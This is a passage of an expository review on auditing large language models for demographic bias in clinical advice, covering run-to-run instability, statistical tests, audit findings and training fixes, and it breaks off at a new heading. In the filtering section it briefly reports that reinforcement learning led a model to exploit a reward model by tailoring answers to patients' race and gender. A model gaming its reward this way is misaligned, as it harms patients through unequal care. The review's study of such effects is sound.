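A flip rate of 15% may indicate bias or only random variation, depending on how often the model changes its decision when the same prompt runs twice, a rate called the instability floor. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this floor for a model that handles a case in stages, from triage and tests to prescriptions and referral. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with the descriptor unchanged and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs make 45 pairs, which gave 4,320 comparisons across the 16 cases and six decisions. The two decisions differed in 8.7% of these comparisons.

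The floor varied by type of decision, from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The researchers gave the model no criteria for "caution", so some of that variation may come from the vague question. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The models with the lowest and highest floors both have about 4 billion parameters, so size didn't predict the floor. A tester therefore can't reuse a floor measured for another model or another decision.

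In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues also compared descriptors. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating an identical prompt changed 5 of 24, so the result is not strong evidence of bias. A difference in the wording of one prompt affected both counts, so neither is reliable. Purkayastha and colleagues found that 20.3% of answers changed when they added demographic openings, but this figure is also hard to judge because they did not report how many answers changed when the prompt stayed the same.

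Testers can lower the floor by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to zero. This removed all disagreement between runs in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. The answers of a model on a commercial server still disagreed 2.3% of the time. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed only 39% of the main model's floor. Both methods change what the audit measures. At temperature zero, a descriptor that moves the chance of an opioid from 49% to 51% will flip the decision every time, but at ordinary settings it would rarely affect the decision. The audit should therefore use the same settings as the hospital or company that runs the model.

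### Why a real effect can hide near the floor

Bellibatlu and colleagues show why subtracting the floor from the flip rate badly understates the amount of bias when the effect is real.

Let p be the probability that the model recommends an opioid with the first descriptor, and q the probability with the second. A flip happens if the model recommends an opioid for only one of the two patients:

Expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

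Running the first prompt twice gives a floor of 2p(1 − p), and running the second twice gives 2q(1 − q). Rearranging the terms gives:

Expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

Suppose the second descriptor raises the chance of an opioid from 50% to 60%. The floors for the two descriptors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%. The 10-point difference adds 0.1², or one percentage point, so the expected flip rate is 50%. A tester who measured the floor only with the first descriptor would find no excess. If the chance rose from 60% to 70%, the expected flip rate would be 46%, which is below the first descriptor's floor of 48%. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair.

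The direction of the flips is much more informative. If the tester runs 400 independent cases once with each descriptor, the expected results in the first example are:

| | Opioid with second descriptor | No opioid with second descriptor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opioid with first descriptor | 120 | 80 |
| No opioid with first descriptor | 120 | 80 |

The model gives the same decision in 200 cases and flips in the other 200, with 120 flips towards an opioid and 80 away from one. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the flips to check whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. A split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. Real results vary around these expected numbers, but an audit of this size would detect the effect in roughly four out of five attempts.

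An audit needs many different cases, since 400 runs of the kidney stone case would only show how the model treats kidney stones. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which a descriptor raised the chance of a decision by ten percentage points in every case. McNemar's test detected this effect in 94% of audits with 300 cases, 44% with 100 and fewer than 1% with 16.

The test rarely detects effects that cancel out across cases. For example, a descriptor might make a model more likely to prescribe opioids for cancer pain but less likely to prescribe them for back pain. When the simulated effect was positive in half the cases and negative in the other half, the test detected it in only 5% of audits, even with 300 cases. Finding such a pattern requires running each case many times with each descriptor and comparing the results case by case. A tester who suspects the pattern in advance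 can also analyse the two kinds of pain separately.

### Sensitivity to any change of wording

Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the wording of a case as well as the patient's sex, and almost any change in wording can affect a language model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence, intending to keep its meaning, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases.

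Rerunning the unchanged prompt is not always a sufficient control. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit on three triage questions with two Llama models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit had more effect than rerunning the prompt, but in 12 of those 14, its effect was not clearly larger than that of a harmless rewording of similar length. Length matters because larger edits change the model's answer more often. For the question of whether a patient could manage at home, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. Bellibatlu and colleagues use similar controls, including an irrelevant detail (eye colour) and an invented nationality.

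Comparing gender swaps with rewording can show whether a model is unusually sensitive to gender, but not whether women get worse advice. If every change in advice after a gender swap gave women weaker treatment, the harm would be the same even if rewording changed the advice just as often, in both directions. A careful audit should therefore use the rewording control and also test whether the changes after a gender swap tend to disadvantage one gender.

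If a model's developer provides the probabilities behind its answers, testers can compare those too. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% is a real change, but it doesn't count as a flip because "yes" is still the more likely answer. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that probability-based measures detected moderate effects that flip rates mostly missed. Some commercial models, including Claude, don't provide these probabilities.

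### Labels, names and dialect

A tester can state a patient's race or suggest it through a name. A stated label is unambiguous, but developers train models to respond carefully to words like "Black", so a model might treat a labelled patient more cautiously than one whose race it infers. A name is closer to what many prompts contain, but it also suggests age, social class and region, and the model may not associate it with the intended group.

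How a test signals a user's race can change its conclusion. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, a stated label or an earlier conversation, and also tested African American dialect. They then measured how each cue shifted the answers and correlated the shifts across cues, with 1 meaning an identical pattern.

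Different cues for the same race had an average correlation of 0.66, while the same cue for different races had a correlation of 0.98. The answers therefore depended more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues suggested that it favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite. An audit should use several cues, starting with those the model will receive in use. A hospital's model may get a race label and a full name from the record, while a public chatbot is more likely to get dialect and past conversations.

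Using several names per group also makes it less likely that the effect of a single name will be mistaken for bias toward a group. Young and Matthews gave each group two names in their own cases. One model, Gemma 3, gave slightly higher pain scores to every other group than to white men, which looked like a small bias against white men. On average, the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, so nearly all of the difference came from one name. The researchers didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be chance, but if Greg Baker had been the only white man's name, they could easily have reported the result as a finding about race. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three lists.

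### Many comparisons and few cases

An audit that compares seven groups with white men runs seven tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. Young and Matthews therefore used the Holm correction, which adjusts each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the descriptor has no effect. The correction multiplies the smallest of the seven p-values by seven, the next by six and so on. Gemma 3 gave higher pain scores to Hispanic women's names, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to about 0.10, so the difference was no longer significant.

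The whole study included 1,386 comparisons, in which chance alone could produce as many as 69 apparent findings. For these comparisons, the researchers used a method that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

Correction makes the number of cases even more important. With only six cases, a comparison by case can't produce a p-value below 0.031, even if all six shift the same way, and no such result can remain significant after correction for seven groups. Because Young and Matthews had written only six cases, and no clinician had reviewed them, they repeated the audit with 50 cases from Q-Pain, an older collection by a clinical expert.

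Auditors who find no bias should report how large a bias they could have missed. One method is to choose a margin and test whether the difference between groups lies within it. Young and Matthews chose one point for pain scores and ten percentage points for opioid decisions. The opioid margin is generous, since a ten-point gap would affect 1,000 of every 10,000 patients. Another method is to plant a known bias and measure how well the audit recovers it, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* does in its triage test.

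### A range of acceptable answers

If a doctor could reasonably prescribe either ibuprofen or a weak opioid for a sprained back, a flip between them is less worrying than a flip from a strong opioid to nothing for a broken thigh bone. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that clinicians who don't know the patient's group set a range of acceptable actions for each case before the audit. Testers can then separate flips within that range from flips that involve a medical error.

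Flips within the range of acceptable answers still matter. If a model always chose the stronger of two acceptable painkillers for white patients and the weaker one for Black patients, no single prescription would be wrong, but the pattern would be biased. Flips that leave the range are more serious, so an audit that counted only flips within it would miss the worst cases.

The ranges may also carry over old inequities. Clinicians usually derive them from guidelines and ordinary practice, so a model could undertreat everyone and stay within the range. The method is still mostly a proposal. Bellibatlu and colleagues have only four draft ranges, which one geriatrician reviewed, and they didn't use them for any of their published figures.

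A list of warranted differences should also state their direction. For example, Bellibatlu and colleagues consider an earlier follow-up appointment or more referrals defensible for a patient with limited English, but not fewer referrals.

### Changing a word and changing a history

A counterfactual audit that changes a patient's race from "Black" to "white" leaves the rest of the record as it was, and that record may reflect earlier unequal care. For example, a Black woman whose doctors dismissed her pain for years may have fewer scans, no diagnosis and a note that she "claims" to be in pain.

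The wording of a note alone can affect a model's advice. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), nine leading models all tended to recommend less intensive care when a note used stigmatising rather than neutral language. An audit that swapped only the patient's race would miss this effect, because both versions would contain the same stigmatising words.

Such an audit also raises the philosophical question of what it changes. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) treats race as a cluster of more specific attributes, each of which may have a different effect. On this view, an audit of job applications varies race by changing details of a résumé, and someone has to decide which details belong to race and how to combine their effects. In a medical record, these details could include a name, a neighbourhood, a type of insurance and a history of missed appointments. Changing more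 of them reflects real patients' lives more closely, but makes it harder to tell which detail changed the model's answer. It seems best to change the race label alone first, then test other details separately and in realistic combinations.

### Human raters and adversarial questions

A model that tells every patient that Black people have thicker skin has a flip rate of zero, so people have to read the answers to find errors like this. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduced EquityMedQA for this purpose. It contains 4,619 examples in seven sets of adversarial questions, which are designed to provoke a bad answer. Some contain a prejudiced assumption, some concern health inequalities or tropical diseases, and others come in pairs that differ in the patient's identity or circumstances.

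Physicians, experts in health equity and members of the public rated answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model from 2023. They looked for six faults: being inaccurate for some groups, leaving groups out, stereotyping, ignoring social causes of inequality, accepting a biased premise, and withholding information or resources from some people. For example, an answer about incontinence might discuss only women who have given birth, leaving out men and other women. An answer about cancer might correctly say that one group tends to be diagnosed later but not mention that its members have less access to testing. Raters can spot both of these faults without comparing answers to different versions of the question.

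For the paired questions, raters also judged whether the ideal answers should differ, which helps separate bias from a warranted difference. Physicians reported bias in 13% of the human-written pairs, and equity experts reported it in 18%.

Equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to the EquityMedQA questions but only 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. The EquityMedQA questions succeed in provoking biased answers, so the 12.6% shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday use. The results also depend on who rates the answers. On one mixed set of questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers, equity experts in 22.0%, and members of the public more often than either. Agreement between raters was modest at best. Pfohl and colleagues generated one answer per question with fixed settings, so their study doesn't show how much the model's answers vary between runs.

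Raters can miss even well-known errors. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim about skin thickness, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended kidney calculators with the old adjustment for race. Raters would probably catch more of these answers if they had a list of debunked claims to check against.

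## What tests have found in clinical recommendations

Counterfactual audits of clinical advice seem to contradict one another. Some found large differences in the advice given to patients whose cases were otherwise identical, while one of the most careful found no disadvantage to women or to any racial group.

### The largest audit

The largest audit, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Mahmud Omar and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025), tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions. One didn't mention any group, and the other 31 identified the patient as a member of one, such as Black, homeless, gay or high-income. The models answered questions about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, producing more than 1.7 million outputs.

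The team compared each model's answers for each version of a case with its answers for the version without a descriptor, and with physicians' judgement of what the case required. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the physicians judged necessary. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended only basic tests or none for patients with low or middle incomes. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

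Apart from the income gap in scans, most of these differences gave marginalised patients more care. Extra care can also be harmful, because invasive procedures carry risks and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can delay heart tests for a gay man with chest pain. With so many outputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of each gap matters more than its p-value.

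### Women and men in emergency triage

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested whether five models would give a woman and a man the same level. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's records. The patients in each pair had the same age, symptoms, vital signs and medicines, but differed in sex and first name. The records had no names, so the researchers invented them.

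| Model | Level changed when sex and name changed | Level changed with name, age and sex removed | Pairs with the woman rated less urgent, per pair with the man rated less urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |

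All five flip rates are above 5%, the limit the researchers had set in advance for random variation. But they measured this variation for only one model, Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeated cases.

Other models appear to have been much less stable, judging by the second column of figures. The researchers removed the name, age and sex to see whether hiding them would reduce bias. This should have made the two prompts in each pair identical, yet DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron gave different levels about as often as before, or more often. The cases may have been harder to rate consistently without the patient's age, so these figures aren't an exact measure of the random variation in the original test. Still, random variation could explain all of the study's most striking figure, Nemotron's 43.8%.

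Random variation can't explain the direction of DeepSeek's changes. The woman got the less urgent level in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%, whereas random changes would split evenly. A flip rate close to the level expected from random variation can therefore hide a bias, as it did for DeepSeek. Gemini had a smaller bias in the same direction, at about 6.7% and 5.0%. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral showed no clear direction, and Nemotron slightly favoured women.

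The bias was strongest for chest pain, where a wrong urgency rating could delay treatment for a heart attack. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Gemini rated the woman less urgent nearly five times as often as the man.

The models' bias differed from the known pattern in human care. Among patients hospitalized with a heart attack, women under 50 have died more than twice as often as men of the same age, and the gap narrows in older patients. Gemini showed no bias against women under 45, but among patients aged 65 and over it rated the woman as less urgent than the man about twice as often as the reverse. Young and Matthews suggest that models may be more likely to attribute an older woman's symptoms to something harmless, such as anxiety or muscle pain.

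When the researchers changed only the stated sex and kept the name, DeepSeek still rated women as less urgent than men more often than the reverse (1.57 to 1), but Gemini's bias disappeared. Gemini's result is hard to interpret because its urgency rating changed in 19.2% of cases, more than when both the sex and name changed. The sex-only test ran on a different server from the main test, which may have caused additional changes.

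Checking calibration alone would have missed DeepSeek's bias, because among patients to whom it gave the same level, the shares of women and men who had needed admission differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The models' disagreement with nurses was a bigger fault than the bias. They matched the nurses' level in only 35% to 44% of cases, and Gemini assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had rated level 1.

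Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested language models on emergency triage and found biases that depended on the combination of sex and race. An audit that tests sex and race separately could miss, for example, a bias that affects only Black women.

### Triage of children and exam questions

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. Each model first rated the urgency of a case with no social information. The researchers then added one social detail at a time, such as the child's race or type of housing, and recorded whether the rating changed. They instructed the models to ignore such details unless they directly changed clinical urgency.

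The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model.

| Phrase added | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

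The two housing phrases changed almost the same share of answers, but in opposite directions. The model treated a homeless child as considerably more urgent than a child with a stable home and the same symptoms, a difference that flip rates alone would not show. The two racial labels had nearly the same effect as each other, both in raising urgency and in lowering it.

Random variation can't explain these results, because this model gave identical answers in five repeated runs. The wording might explain some of them, since the researchers didn't test a harmless phrase of similar length. A more urgent rating for a child who needs an interpreter may also be sensible caution, because staff may have less information about the symptoms. A less urgent rating given because a family is well off or has a stable home is harder to justify.

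Larger models and models with medical training were not reliably better. Phrases about race or language changed 53% of the ratings from gpt-oss-120b and 40% of those from MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model from Google, compared with 19% for Qwen2.5-7B. On a second set of 245 cases in the style of the triage handbook, such phrases changed only 26% of gpt-oss-120b's ratings. The paper's tables are hard to reconcile for some of the other large models, so a precise ranking of the ten wouldn't be reliable.

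*FairMedQA* (2025) measured accuracy instead of changes in advice. It used 801 case descriptions to create 4,806 pairs of exam questions that differed in the patient's group. According to a summary by Young and Matthews, the accuracy of 12 models differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points, or 3 to 19 more wrong answers per 100 questions about one group than about another. Because exam questions have a single correct answer, such a gap is more clearly a fault than a change between two reasonable treatments. But accuracy for the best and worst of several groups will differ somewhat by chance, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of bias.

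### Pain treatment

The pain audit by Young and Matthews had very different results from their triage study. In November 2026 they tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings, such as reasoning on or off. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some tests stated the patient's race and sex, and others used names. None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study.

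The results are good evidence that any bias in pain scores is very small. In the 50 cases from the Q-Pain collection, they were precise enough to rule out differences larger than about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-10 scale.

When the researchers corrected only for the seven comparisons within each test, six differences remained significant, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to white men with the same condition.

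The evidence on opioids is weaker. In the six cases the researchers wrote themselves, they couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. In the Q-Pain cases, they could exclude differences larger than five points in 170 of 238 comparisons of whether a model offered an opioid. They could exclude differences larger than about 16 points in every comparison, both for offering an opioid and for choosing the higher dose.

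In a 2008 study of emergency department patients with abdominal pain, Esther Chen and colleagues found that 56% of men and 45% of women received an opioid. A gap that large would matter, but the pain audit couldn't have ruled one out for some configurations.

The Q-Pain cases also left little doubt about whether to offer an opioid. The expert who wrote them gave the same reference answer to all 50, an opioid at the lower dose, and nine of the 17 configurations tested offered white men an opioid in at least 95% of answers. The audit therefore can't show whether models treat groups equally when it is unclear whether to offer an opioid and stereotypes about drug-seeking might have more influence.

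Differences between models were much larger than differences between patients. For white men with stated labels, Gemma 3 recommended the higher dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. The 6% figure came from a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' own computer. A higher-precision copy on a commercial server recommended the higher dose in 31% of answers, but the software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the cause. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of one configuration applies to another.

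Other studies have also found no effect. Cameron Young and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real pain cases, presenting each case with every combination of race and sex. Neither characteristic affected the models' pain scores or opioid recommendations. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* specified 36 comparisons in advance across hiring, lending and triage, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

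### Stigmatising language and social circumstances

The way a previous doctor wrote about a patient may affect a model's advice more than the patient's race and sex do. *Artificial Intolerance* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on cases of sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Clinical experts wrote each case in neutral language, then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with wording that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" They kept vital signs and test results the same.

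The models chose one of four treatment plans for each case, and the researchers scored the plans 0, 50 or 100, with higher scores for more extensive care. A single stigmatising sentence lowered the scores, and additional ones lowered them further. Expressions of doubt had the greatest effect on treatment. Fibromyalgia was the most affected of the four conditions, possibly because no blood test or scan can confirm it, which leaves the model little objective evidence to weigh against the doubt.

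Each case also appeared in 128 versions with different combinations of descriptors, such as name, age, race and sex. Changing the descriptors had far less effect than the stigmatising language.

The scoring assumes that more treatment is better, which isn't always true. A patient with knee pain, for instance, scored 100 only if the model ordered an MRI scan and referred the patient to a surgeon. Some replacements also changed the medical information slightly. One replaced a description of how often a patient had pain crises with the claim that he was "narcotic dependent", which a careful doctor might also take into account. The study had no control with harmless rewording, but that would be unlikely to push all nine models towards less treatment.

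Stigmatising language in patient notes could racially bias a model's recommendations even if the model ignores racial labels. In 2022, Michael Sun and colleagues reported that at a Chicago medical centre, the odds of having a negative descriptor, such as "noncompliant" or "agitated", in their notes were about 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. A model that recommends less treatment when notes contain such words would then recommend less for Black patients on average.

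Philip Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, checked changes in triage against patients' outcomes. According to Young and Matthews, the team found that a history of psychiatric illness, frequent emergency visits, homelessness, age and substance use all led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

Outcomes help in judging whether a model was right to change a patient's priority, because some of these descriptors can be medically relevant. A patient who drinks heavily may be shaking because of alcohol withdrawal, which can be fatal, so a model could have a good reason to change that patient's priority. A change made for a good reason should make the ranking of patients more accurate. If a model moves a homeless patient down the queue and that patient turns out to be among the sickest, the change was harmful whatever the reason.

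### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is that newer models are less biased, but the evidence is mixed. Q-Pain found differences between groups in the answers of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later audits of pain treatment mostly didn't find them in newer models. But Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated women's chest pain as less urgent than men's, even though both are newer than GPT-4, which showed no bias in pain treatment.

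The results for gpt-oss-120b test this explanation better, because two of the audits included that model. In the audit of children's triage, adding a race or language changed more than half of its ratings of real cases. In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity changed its answers at most about four percentage points more often than repeating the same prompt did. Both audits used the same model, though the settings may have differed, so differences between the tests must explain much of the contrast.

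Differences between the tasks partly explain why tests have found different amounts of bias. DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women was about 9 to 1 for chest pain but only 1.45 to 1 for psychiatric complaints, so an audit limited to psychiatric cases would have found little bias. In the Q-Pain cases, the clinical details explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain scores, which left little for race or sex to explain. Racial bias in pain treatment is also well known, and developers may have trained models to avoid it. Fewer people have written about models that underestimate chest pain in older women.

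Results also depend on the type of descriptor. Where racial labels have an effect, it is often towards more care for Black patients, as Omar and colleagues found for urgent care. In the pain audit, Black patients received slightly higher average pain scores than white patients in 15 of 17 configurations when the prompt stated their race, and in 12 of 17 when it only gave a name. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that training teaches models to respond carefully to a stated race. Homelessness and stigmatising language had clearer effects in the audits that included them. An audit that covers only race and sex will therefore tend to be more reassuring than one that also covers patients' circumstances and the language of their notes.

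Some flip rates are so high because they include unmeasured noise. The pain audit measured this noise for every configuration by repeating the same prompt, and found that changing the patient's identity typically changed answers only half a percentage point more often than repetition did. However, noise tends to cancel out over thousands of cases, so it doesn't explain consistent gaps such as the one in DeepSeek's ratings of chest pain.

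The choice of baseline can also change a result considerably. Aljohani and colleagues compared each answer with the answer to a prompt with no social information. Even the label "White" changed 15.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, so much of the 19.0% for "Non-Hispanic Black" comes from adding any label. The pain audit compared each group with white men, which removes most of this effect.

Comparing a model with physicians can also overstate its bias if the model recommends too much care for everyone. Suppose physicians think 5% of patients need a mental health assessment, while a model recommends one for 20% of patients with no descriptor and 30% of gay patients. The model would recommend assessments for gay patients six times as often as physicians would, but only 1.5 times as often as it does for patients with no descriptor. Most of the sixfold difference would arise because the model recommends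 assessments too often for all patients. The figure of six to seven times from Omar and colleagues may partly reflect the same problem.

Differences in task and descriptor probably explain most of the real disagreement between audits, while noise and the choice of baseline exaggerate the gaps between their headline figures. The age of the model seems to explain the least, although no audit has tested older and newer models on the full range of tasks and descriptors.

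### Untested models and real patients

The four audits of pain, stigmatising language, triage by sex and children's triage all leave out the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newest models they tested from these companies were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from early 2026, and only *Artificial Intolerance* included them. The pain audit ran in November 2026 but used smaller, cheaper models from the three companies. Its newest model was Beam, an open model that Reflection AI had released a month earlier. A hospital that uses a flagship model can't assume it has the same faults or good results as the models tested.

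Most of the tests also used short descriptions and asked for a brief answer. In an emergency department, a nurse sees how the patient looks, breathes and walks, and may hear from a relative or an ambulance crew. Young and Matthews included none of this in their triage cases, and they warn that their figures measure changes in a model's answers, not harm to patients.

How much harm a biased model does depends on what staff do with its advice. In that audit, the woman in a pair got the less urgent level from DeepSeek more often than the man did, by about 44 pairs per 1,000. If nurses corrected nine out of ten such ratings, about four extra women per 1,000 would still get a level that was too low. If nurses who already tended to underestimate women's chest pain took the model's rating as confirmation, the number could be much higher. To measure this, a hospital would have to record the model's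 recommendation, the nurse's decision and the eventual diagnosis for the same patients.

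## Guardrails built in during training

A developer can try to prevent bias and false claims before anyone uses a model, starting with the choice of training text. The developer can then add matched cases that differ only in the descriptor, or change the training objective, which is the quantity that training is designed to minimise or maximise.

### Choosing and filtering text

Filtering removes unwanted text, such as pages from sites that sell false cures, from the training data. But it misses race-based medicine in respected journals and indirect clues to a patient's race.

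Even a model that starts out treating groups alike can become less fair during later training. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 prompts, choosing only conversations that never referred to a person. The resulting model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model (a second program that imitates people's preferences) scored them, and training made the high-scoring answers more likely. The model became more helpful, but its answers to prompts that differed only in race or gender became less alike.

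The reward model was partly responsible because it scored an answer slightly higher when the prompt named the group the language model had written it for, even if the answer didn't mention the group. So the language model could get higher scores by tailoring its answers to race and gender. The team filtered only the fine-tuning text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered all the pretraining text.

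Another approach is to rebalance the data so that each group appears equally often. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that write reports on chest X-rays. White patients were the largest group in the data, but the models usually wrote their best reports for Black patients, who had less than half as many images. Having fewer images therefore wasn't the main cause of the gaps between groups. On a score that penalises clinically significant errors, the gap between racial groups was 15 points for a model trained with rebalancing by race, age and sex, and 8 points for a similar model trained without it.

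### Adding matched cases

Matched-case augmentation adds copies of a case with different patient descriptors, such as race, but the same correct answer. Suppose the training data contain 100 white patients, 70 of whom received an opioid, and 100 Black patients with similar injuries, 50 of whom did. If the developer adds a copy of every case with the other race, each group has 200 cases, and 120 of them (60%) include an opioid. Race no longer helps the model predict the treatment. But if 60% is too low, the model will undertreat both groups.

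In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could reduce bias, using difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. They excluded cases about pregnancy and women's health, varied the patient's gender and ethnicity in the rest, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on balanced sets of these cases. One version learned to choose the diagnosis or next step from a list, and another learned to write explanations. The training reduced some biases but could introduce new ones, particularly between ethnic groups.

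Some of those changes may be due to chance. When the same researchers tested three larger OpenAI models without fine-tuning, most differences in accuracy between groups were below 2.5 percentage points, and gaps that small can easily shift from one test to the next.

### Preference training with a neutral teacher

Matched cases change the examples but leave the objective alone. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, proposed an early method that changes the objective. It uses a teacher model, in this case Google's Gemini, and builds its training data as follows:

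1. The teacher answers a medical question that doesn't mention the patient's group.
2. The software picks a race, ethnicity or gender at random, and the teacher adds it to the question.
3. The model in training answers the new question twice.
4. Another program measures how close each answer is in meaning to the teacher's neutral answer. The closer one becomes the preferred answer, and the other becomes the rejected answer.

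For example, the neutral question might ask how to treat a broken wrist, and the teacher might recommend a splint and strong pain relief. If the new question describes the patient as a Black woman, and only one of the model's two answers includes strong pain relief, that answer will probably be preferred.

The loss for each question is:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log π(y₁ | x)/n₁ − log π(y₂ | x)/n₂] − γ)

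x is the question with the descriptor, y₁ is the preferred answer, and y₂ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and n is the answer's length in tokens, included so that long answers don't lose merely because they are long. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β controls how much a difference between the two answers counts, and γ is the lead the preferred answer should have. The loss is low when the model assigns a clearly higher probability per token to the preferred answer than to the rejected one.

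Suppose β is 2 and γ is 0.5. If the average log probability per token is −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.2 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.74. If training moves these averages to −0.9 and −1.5, the loss falls to 0.40.

This method pulls the answers for Black and white patients towards the teacher's neutral answer and never compares them with each other, so a mistake by the teacher can spread to every group. Poulain and colleagues also acknowledge that the two candidate answers may be equally fair or equally unfair, since the preferred answer is only the one closer to the teacher's.

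One study trained four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,500 questions from EquityMedQA, the adversarial collection by Pfohl and colleagues. It then tested them on other tasks, covering pain treatment, referrals and scans, and triage judgements. Before this training, one medical model, OpenBioLLM, gave different groups probabilities more than 15 percentage points apart in 6 of 10 questions about imaging, with a largest gap of 35 points. Training reduced the average gap in all four models, and no statistically significant differences remained in triage. The method worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher instead of learning from another model.

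The improvement on new tasks is the most encouraging part of the study. The evidence about quality is weaker. Accuracy on 500 questions about research abstracts didn't fall much, but those questions don't test whether patients would get better pain treatment. The study's main measure is the largest gap between two groups, which would also shrink if the model treated the better-treated group worse.

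Preference training can also target misinformation. *MediEval* (2025) describes a method that pairs a supported statement about a patient with a false one. If the model prefers the false statement, the penalty grows with the square of its preference, so a strong preference is penalized far more than a slight one. A developer could use such pairs to teach a model to reject the old race-based multiplier for estimating kidney function.

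### Correcting the reward

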